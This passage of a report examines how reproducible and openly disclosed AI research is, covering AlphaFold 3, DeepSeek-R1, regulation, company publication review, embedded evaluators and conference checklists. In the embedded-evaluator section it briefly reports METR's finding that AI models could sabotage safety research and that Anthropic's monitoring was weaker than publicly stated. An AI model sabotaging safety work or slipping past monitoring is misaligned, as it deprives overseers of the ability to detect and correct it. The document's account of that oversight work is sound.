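Scientists outside DeepMind have mostly responded by building their own versions. Chai-1 and Boltz-1 appeared in 2024, and *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations (2026)* also lists Protenix, a reproduction from ByteDance, and a preview of OpenFold3. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery (2026)* says the dispute over the closed release spurred the development of Boltz-1. The first Boltz-1 preprint came out on November 20, 2024, nine days after DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code.

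Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 took months, as the letter predicted, but several teams did it. That fits Hicsonmez and colleagues' argument that secrecy delays a competitor only briefly.

The rebuilt models support the paper's main scientific claim, that one program can predict many kinds of molecular complex, but they are weaker evidence for its exact scores. AlphaFold 3 still predicts protein structure better than Boltz-1 and Boltz-2, according to the antiviral benchmarking paper from May 2026, even though the Boltz developers added simple physical rules to improve accuracy. Its lead might come from details missing from the pseudocode, differences in training, or choices the Boltz teams made for their own reasons. Outsiders can't easily separate these causes without the original training code.

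Tests that run AlphaFold 3 itself need its weights, and the license still prevents some of them. *BioEmu2 (2026)*, from November 2026, compared several structure-prediction models on two benchmarks but left out AlphaFold 3 "for licensing reasons". DeepMind's terms of use for the weights and the model's predictions date from November 9, 2024, and *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction (2026)* cites them as still in force two years later. As that paper's title indicates, running the model from the same random starting value on different hardware can change which structure ranks first. This matters most to someone who relies on a single prediction, since such differences may even out in an average over hundreds of structures.

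Comparisons between models are also complicated by their training cutoffs, the dates after which developers used no more structures. A model with a later cutoff may have been trained on some of the test cases. *BioEmu2* excluded Boltz-2 for this reason. It also removed 584 cases from one benchmark because scientists had deposited the underlying structures before the cutoff date, although the database released them afterward. *Blitz (2026)* warns against treating every comparison as a test on unseen cases, because cutoffs differ.

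None of this work has overturned the 2024 results, and AlphaFold 3 remained a leading model for protein structure two years later.

### DeepSeek-R1, a company model that went through peer review

In September 2025 *Nature* published a paper about R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on quite different terms. DeepSeek had released a preprint and the model's weights in January, and anyone could download the weights. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review.

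The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model was trained on problems with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and an automatic check rewarded those that were correct and properly formatted, which made similar answers more likely. An early version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The paper gives the equations, prompt template, length of training and main settings.

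Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, in response to the reviewers, the DeepSeek team toned down language that made the model sound human and added technical details, including the kinds of data used and how safe the model was. *Nature* published the reviewers' exchanges with the team alongside the paper.

The exchanges cover whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, as researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected. Readers could not have settled this from the paper. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from the web, which contains text written by other AI systems. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' attempts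 to replicate the work showed that the method could probably succeed without copying.

Those replications could show that the training method works, but not what DeepSeek actually used. DeepSeek published samples of its training data, along with statistics and a description of how it generated the data, but withheld the full set. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, whose author also published a formal critique, objects that even the 83-page supplement did not explain where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it raised bias or copyright problems.

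The missing data also limits what the test scores can prove. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that a fixed set of questions can't show whether a model is reasoning or remembering, since the answers may have been in its training data. He still praised DeepSeek for opening its work to scrutiny.

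The two companies withheld nearly opposite things.

| Part | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | AlphaFold 3, from November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public databases | Public databases | Samples only |
| Method | Pseudocode | Pseudocode and code to run the model | Equations and written description |
| Settings | Published | Published | Published |
| Weights | Withheld | On request, for academics | Public |
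| Outside testing | Limited web server | Non-commercial users | Anyone |

DeepSeek's example weakens the idea that companies will avoid peer review if journals expect openness. But DeepSeek had released its model's weights eight months before publication, so it had little left to protect, whereas Isomorphic Labs planned to earn money from what its model could do.

### What editors can do after publication

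Editors have less leverage after a paper is published. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, explains when to use the main types of notice.

Journals publish a correction when a paper contains an error but its main findings still stand. They publish an expression of concern when a paper is in doubt and the matter is unresolved, for example because the evidence is inconclusive, an investigation will take a long time, or the authors' institution refuses to investigate. A retraction means that readers should not rely on the paper. COPE advises retraction when editors have clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether through honest error or fabrication, and also for problems such as plagiarism. Retraction is meant to correct the literature, and punishing the authors is left to their institution. Journals also publish addenda, which add information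 without withdrawing anything, as *Nature* did for AlphaFold 3 and, in 2024, for Google's disputed chip-design paper.

The earlier X-ray examples show how these notices apply to omissions. In the best-of-thirty version, a correction would have to replace the published score with the average, which is below the older program's score. The paper's main claim would then be false, so a retraction would be more suitable. A retraction would also suit the hidden cropping. During an investigation of either case, the editor could publish an expression of concern. If the authors showed their test images only to reviewers, an addendum could explain how other researchers can apply for access.

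Openly withholding code fits none of COPE's usual grounds for retraction, because it isn't evidence that a result is wrong. An editor who regrets accepting such a paper can ask the authors to release the code, but can't easily force them. In 2003, the National Research Council committee found that a letter from the editor often settled a complaint about sharing. If authors still refused, some editors would consider barring them from publishing in the journal again, and the committee suggested that a journal could name them in a dedicated section. It also wanted journals to state the consequences of refusal in their instructions to authors.

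## Which rules apply to research done inside companies?

Most of the rules covered so far do not apply to a company that pays for its own AI research and posts the results on its own website. This gap now matters more. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how the center of AI research has moved from universities to private laboratories, whose systems outsiders struggle to reproduce or contest.

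Suppose a company, rather than a university team, trained the X-ray program thirty times and presented the best score as typical. Whether anyone could hold the company to account would depend on who paid for the work, where the company published it and what it told its customers.

### Funders, journals, professional bodies and employers

American misconduct rules apply to federally funded research. A startup that built the X-ray program with a grant from the National Institutes of Health would have to follow the HHS rule, including its procedures for handling allegations, and HHS could bar researchers who committed misconduct from federal funding. A company that used its own money would not have to follow the rule, and a funding ban would not affect a company that never applies for grants. The European Commission likewise requires everyone who takes its research grants, including companies,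 to follow ALLEA's code of conduct, but companies without a grant don't have to.

Journal and conference rules bind only the authors who submit papers, and the main penalties are rejection and retraction. A company that dislikes the rules can post its paper elsewhere. DeepSeek voluntarily submitted R1 to peer review, and *Nature* published DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper without the code.

Professional codes bind individuals. The ACM's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018) requires members to be open with the "appropriate parties" about what a system can and cannot do, so an employee might satisfy it by telling a manager. A deliberately misleading claim violates the code. Members must also protect trade secrets unless they have evidence that the law or the code has been broken. ACM can expel a member, but it has no power over the member's employer.

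The remaining source of duty is the company's own policy, which the company writes, enforces and can change. A published policy has more force, because regulators can treat a broken public promise as deception.

### Deceptive claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company no matter who funded its research. Federal law forbids deceptive commercial practices. Since 1983 the FTC has interpreted these as claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it.

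The agency has applied this standard to an accuracy figure similar to the one in the X-ray paper. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53% accurate on general text in independent tests, because its model had been trained only on academic writing. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and keep the evidence for any future claims.

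If the X-ray company advertised the 90% figure to hospitals, it could face a similar case, and the 29 unreported runs would be part of the evidence. Such a case would be harder to bring over a technical report unconnected to a sale. The evidence in an investigation goes to the agency, and a settlement need not make the test data public, so other scientists may learn that a number was wrong without being able to recompute it.

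CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC was examining the two companies for possible consumer-protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The reported subjects do not include the reproducibility of research, though documents about safeguards may show whether the companies' public claims about safety had support.

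### Laws on advanced AI

Several newer laws require disclosure regardless of who funds the research. They cover developers of the most powerful or most general models, so probably none of them would apply to the X-ray company.

| Law | Who must comply | What it makes public |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model, with a summary of risk assessments |
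| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers | Safety frameworks; annual independent audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | A summary of the content used in training |

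The three state laws also require companies to report serious safety incidents to the authorities. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's fines for a first violation can also reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

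SB 53 comes closest to a rule on omissions. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this would not normally cover a misleading score on a mathematics test.

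Of these disclosures, only the European summary deals mainly with training data. In the European Commission's template, companies list their main data sources, including large public datasets and the internet domains from which they collected the most text. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by volume. The Commission enforces the duty and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

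The list of domains helps a publisher who wants to know whether a company used its website. It is much less useful to a scientist checking a benchmark score, because it cannot show whether particular test questions were in the training data, and nobody could rebuild the training set from it. The European summary covers only one of the eight things on which the X-ray result depended, and only in outline. None of the four laws makes a company publish its test cases, its prompts or the number of versions it tried. They were written for other purposes, mainly safety and copyright.

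### Review before publication

Company researchers usually need their employer's permission to publish. Internal reviewers check papers for errors, trade secrets and private data. Unlike most journal reviewers, they work for the company whose products the paper may criticize.

In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or classifying people by race or gender. In at least three cases, according to internal communications and interviews, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems.

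The story appeared weeks after Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She said Google fired her, while the company said she resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper dwelt on harms without discussing efforts to reduce them, and that the company was improving its review process. In February 2021, Reuters reported that managers had promised staff a clearer procedure, under which most papers would need no extra vetting.

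Google's review later became stricter for commercial reasons, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 after speaking to seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers. They said that strategic papers about generative AI faced a six-month embargo and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues a paper was worth releasing. Some said the company was reluctant to publish work that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look bad. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

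Similar complaints have come from OpenAI and Meta. In December 2025, Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after warning colleagues of a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Other sources said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing findings on economic harm. OpenAI said that its economists do rigorous work on both the benefits and the disruption that AI may bring. In September 2025, the Washington Post reported allegations by current and former Meta employees that company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples and said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022.

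Most of these accounts come from anonymous sources or from people in dispute with their employer, and no outsider knows how many papers the companies have blocked. An embargo delays a paper without changing its contents. But when a manager asks for a finding to be softened or an unfavorable comparison to be dropped, the published paper discloses neither the omission nor the request. Employees who object also take a risk. One former Google engineer has alleged in a lawsuit that the company fired him for disputing its 2021 chip-design paper.

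### Outside evaluators inside the company

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside organizations access to internal models and records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are therefore to see the material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

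METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has the deepest access of any outside evaluator at Anthropic. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. They do not normally see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture to prevent leaks, since evaluators also work with its competitors, and adds that architecture seldom matters when assessing risk.

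METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them, but METR may tell readers what access it really had. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* notes that Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison is somewhat generous, because bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR is there by invitation.

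METR's reviews from the same year show what inside access can add. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It could also draw on confidential material, which, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from an earlier report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

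On October 20 METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on models that act against their developers' intentions. METR had agreed to the work before the new terms existed, so Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. As 春夏冬 recounts, METR accepted that the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. The private version of Anthropic's report contained examples of worrying behavior and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought that two ways models could sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

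Readers got less from the next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. The main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

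Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated purpose of the redactions was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and tell readers which ones depended on redacted material.

The access uncovered a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk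 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Two of these groups have published detailed terms.

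| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two public reports | Own report, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
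| Redaction | Fixed categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI also decides which extra material Transluce may see and must approve Transluce's staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce accepts no payment, will publish a record of the requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

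Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also request delays in publication. But it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, according to a statement by Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

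Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

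The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Apollo could hardly have complained in public under an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

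Evaluators' funding is another weak point. Anthropic argues that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, saying that no shared or government fund exists yet. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra has a more basic objection. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Her argument applies less strongly to ordinary test scores, because scientists largely agree on how to recompute an accuracy. A trustworthy evaluator who has seen all thirty runs could tell readers most of what they need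 to know about such a score.

### What drug companies have to disclose

Drug companies have comparable commercial secrets, but US law makes them disclose far more about their experiments. Before the law changed, they too could leave out bad results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials in the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the published articles. The FDA considered 38 of the trials (51%) positive. In the medical literature, 94% appeared positive, because most of the disappointing trials either went unpublished or were presented favorably. This is the best-of-thirty problem across an industry, and Turner's team could measure it only because the FDA had the full list of trials.

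Consumer-protection law contributed to the reform. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden unfavorable results on the use of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The company denied wrongdoing, paid $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that their sponsors had not registered in advance. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of trials on the US government's register rose from 13,153 to 22,714 over those months. A 2007 US law then required registration of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. Sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, state the main outcome they will measure, and usually post summary results within a year of collecting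 the last data on that outcome. Fines can exceed $10,000 a day.

Sponsors of clinical trials often miss the legal deadline for reporting results. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of them, but only 41% on time. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-government sponsors. The FDA had not yet fined anyone for failing to report.

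Registration may nevertheless have changed what trials find. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, after registration became standard. One explanation is that researchers could no longer choose a favorable outcome after seeing the data. Better standard care might also account for some of the change, because it makes a new treatment harder to distinguish from the old one.

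An AI version would have developers state, before testing a model, which benchmarks they will use, how many runs they will make and which number they will report. The best-of-thirty company would then have to publish its 87% average or visibly break its plan. Like the drug register, this would not make training data or code public, so it would address selective reporting more than reproducibility.

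Copying the whole drug-trial system for AI research would be difficult. A drug trial is hard to run in secret because it needs patients, hospitals and an ethics committee. A company can train and test thousands of versions of a model without anyone outside noticing. The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug, which gives sponsors a strong reason to hand over complete results. No American agency has a comparable general power over the release of AI models.

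A narrower register could cover only the scores that a company publishes when it releases a model. The company could still leave runs unregistered, and outsiders could not see them, though embedded evaluators might. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI already covers many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. A similar right to inspect a company's experiment logs would let an evaluator compare the number of runs made with the number reported.

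## How often do AI papers and company reports leave out what a checker needs?

Nobody keeps a register of AI experiments, so nobody knows how many results go unreported. Several teams have, however, counted how often published papers come with code and data. Most papers at the leading conferences now do, but the code seldom covers every result. The companies that build the largest models often disclose little about how they built them.

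### What conferences ask for

Four of the five leading AI conferences have a reproducibility checklist. According to Coakley and colleagues, NeurIPS introduced the first one in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR, the fifth, only invites authors to add a reproducibility statement.

NeurIPS (2026) rejects any paper that lacks the checklist without sending it to reviewers. Authors answer its 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", usually adding a sentence or two of justification, and the answers are published with the paper.

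Two of the questions matter most to a checker. The first is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, and NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably. The second is whether the authors provide their code and data. Here "no" is acceptable, and the conference's guidelines give "no because the code is proprietary" as an example. NeurIPS has used that wording since at least 2022. None of the journal policies described earlier lists commercial advantage as a reason for withholding code or data.

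NeurIPS does require some reasonable way to check a result. A clear description is enough for a new algorithm, while for a company's secret model it may be enough to let registered researchers use it. The team behind the X-ray program could keep its code and weights private if other researchers could send X-rays to a hosted copy.

The NeurIPS guidelines also touch on selective reporting. Authors should disclose whether the whole project took more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of failed or preliminary runs. Researchers who published only the best of thirty runs would have to disclose that there were others, but not their scores.

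The rules are stricter for papers whose main contribution is a tool for testing other people's models. In its 2026 call for papers on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS requires working code for a new benchmark at submission, and failure to comply is grounds for rejection without review. The main conference's policy was weaker in 2020, when code was "expected but not enforced" (NeurIPS, 2020).

### Who checks the answers?

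Usually nobody checks the code, since reviewers don't have to open the supplementary files that contain it. NeurIPS can investigate a paper at any time and revoke its publication for violating the conference's code of ethics, which calls for papers to include enough information to reproduce their results. But this seems to depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it.

A paper can earn one ACM badge if its authors put their files in a public archive, and another if a reviewer got the files to work. Separate badges mark papers whose main results another team has obtained, with or without the authors' files. Authors choose whether to apply, and none of the five conferences above is an ACM event.

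A few volunteers try to reproduce published papers through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which the computer scientist Joelle Pineau launched in 2018. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the challenge became an official track of the December 2026 NeurIPS conference. Entrants must first get their study accepted by a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the organizers value a careful failed reproduction as much as a successful one. Participants choose which papers to test, so their success rate would be weak evidence about AI papers in general.

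Coakley and colleagues tested whether checklists have changed what authors disclose. They tracked seven items, including code, hardware and the split between training and test data, and compared how fast disclosure of each was growing before and after each conference introduced its checklist or statement. Growth was faster afterward in only 15 of 35 comparisons, which is about what chance would produce. The clearest exception was hardware at NeurIPS, where the share of papers describing it grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before and 11.7 afterward. Authors may have complied because describing hardware takes only a sentence and reveals nothing they would want to withhold.

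This test is slightly biased against the checklists. Once most papers report an item, its reporting rate has little room to rise, so growth would slow with or without a checklist.

### How many papers come with code and data

For the same study, Coakley and colleagues had a language model read 56,800 papers published at the five conferences between 2014 and 2024 and record which of the seven items each one reported. About 52,000 of the papers reported experiments. The team also labeled 160 of the papers by hand. On six of nine questions, the model scored above 90% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

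| Share of experimental papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Code available | 13% | 69% |
| Public datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The team estimated from these shares, without rerunning the papers, that the proportion of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. It applied the success rates from the small study mentioned earlier, which were 86% for papers with code and data and 33% for papers with data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only data, and 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% is about 64%. But the 86% comes from seven papers, so the true success rate for papers with both could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. The team also counted all papers with private data as not reproducible.

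Another weakness of the figure for code is that a link in the text was enough, and the model did not check whether the link worked or what it led to. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Collberg and Proebsting tried to run the code from computer science papers and succeeded less than half the time.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined the code that papers link to. They drew 100 experimental papers at random from the main track of NeurIPS 2025 and had an AI agent compare each paper's claims with its code. A second, independent pass then tried to refute the agent's findings. The team could retrieve code for 87 of the papers. In only 8% of cases, the agent found the code that produced every result it traced.

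The gap between 87% and 8% is useful, but the 8% is a rough estimate. It comes from a random sample of 100 papers, so the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. A paper missing the script for just one result is excluded, even if the rest of its code is excellent. The 8% also counts papers whose code exists, which doesn't guarantee that running it gives the published numbers.

The agent flagged 609 discrepancies across the 87 papers, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them high or medium severity. Most were missing pieces of code or mismatches between paper and code, like those Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected. Others were bugs or serious flaws in method.

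Eleven machine-learning researchers then judged 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They considered two (1.7%) incorrect and twelve (10%) either incorrect or trivial. This low rate of false alarms does not measure how many problems the agent missed. It also does not measure how often the agent failed to find a script that was there, which would make the 8% too low. An audit of code can also miss selective reporting entirely.

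Medical research shares much less. OncLive's *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026) summarizes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in October. Researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and MIT used AI to help review about 4,000 published studies of clinical prediction models, which estimate things like a patient's diagnosis or chance of recovery. The X-ray program would be one of these. Only 12% of the studies shared code, and that code was rarely reproducible. Rates varied widely between journals and countries.

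Privacy may explain why doctors withhold patient records, but code rarely contains any. Missing code matters a good deal for a program with millions of weights, but less for some of these models, which are short formulas that a paper can print in full.

### What happens when journals demand the files

Economics is a useful comparison because several of its leading journals have for years required authors to publish a replication package (the data and code behind an article). In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) downloaded all 4,452 available packages for articles published since 2000 in five top journals. A language model reran the calculations and compared the results with the published ones. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

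A flag means that at least one published number didn't match the rerun, so it doesn't follow that 78% of economics articles are wrong. The cause might be a mistake in the analysis, a typing error in a table, a newer version of the software, an incomplete package or a slip by the language model. Articles also contain many numbers. If an article had 150, each with an independent 1% chance of failing to match, the chance of at least one mismatch would be 78%.

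The share of studies that reproduce also depends on how close a new result must be to count as a match. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a similar exercise in which a language model reanalyzed published studies and estimated the size of each effect on a standardized scale. Its estimate fell within 0.05 of the original for 24% of the studies and within 0.20 for 50%.

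Schwartz and colleagues say that their workflow doesn't aim to evaluate articles, that the work is still in progress, and that their figures are less complete for appendices than for articles. Schwartz was a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models, but the company doesn't endorse the results.

The team also used the packages to test whether findings depend on a handful of observations. In 963 of the 1,908 articles tested, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Such a change may not undermine an article's main finding, because an estimate close to zero can easily double and the affected estimate need not be the main one. Nobody could run this test on a paper whose data are missing.

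Economics has a high rate of flags partly because the field is more open. Fewer people have been able to rerun AI papers, so fewer flags would not show that AI papers are more reliable.

### Company reports on their models

Conference reviewers may ask for missing details, but companies often publish reports about their own models without such review. The best-known example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* from March 2023. It gave GPT-4's scores on many professional and academic exams, but no details of the model's architecture or size, the hardware and computing power used, how OpenAI assembled the training data, or the training method. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Three years earlier, its paper on GPT-3 had stated the number of weights, 175 billion, and listed the training datasets.

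OpenAI declared this omission, but it still limited what readers could check. For instance, OpenAI reported that it had searched the training data for exam questions, but nobody outside the company could repeat the search without that data.

Since 2023, a team from Stanford and other universities has scored companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Its Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, including the sources of training data, energy use and the rules for customers. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), reports that the average score fell by 17 points in a year, nearly back to its 2023 level.

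| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the team's own search for six |

The trend is hard to interpret because the method changed between editions. Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies disclosing new information in reports the team had requested. In 2025 the team replaced many indicators, made several others stricter, and added some companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also says the fall should be interpreted in light of the new criteria.

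Part of the decline still looks real. Six companies that the team had also scored the year before each lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. New entrants can't explain those losses, although tougher criteria might explain the smaller ones. Some companies also clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs reported how much computing power and energy went into its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was still one of the three highest scorers.

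The total score is a rough guide to whether anyone can check a company's results, since a company can also earn points for a clear usage policy. The findings on testing are more relevant. Most companies publish many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that the companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

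Companies that release their models' weights don't always disclose much else. Among those that do release weights, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points, while IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. IBM's 95 is the highest score any company has received, so a company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mostly to other businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure than a company competing to build the most capable model.

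### Do companies share less than universities?

Coakley and colleagues cite two older studies, both of papers from 2016 or earlier, which found that papers with industry authors shared code less often than academic papers. In the data from Coakley's team, academic papers did better until 2017 and industry papers did better from 2018 on. Over the whole period, industry papers did better in 200 of 378 comparisons, each covering one item at one conference in one year. Academic papers did better in 177, and one was a tie. The difference is small enough to be chance.

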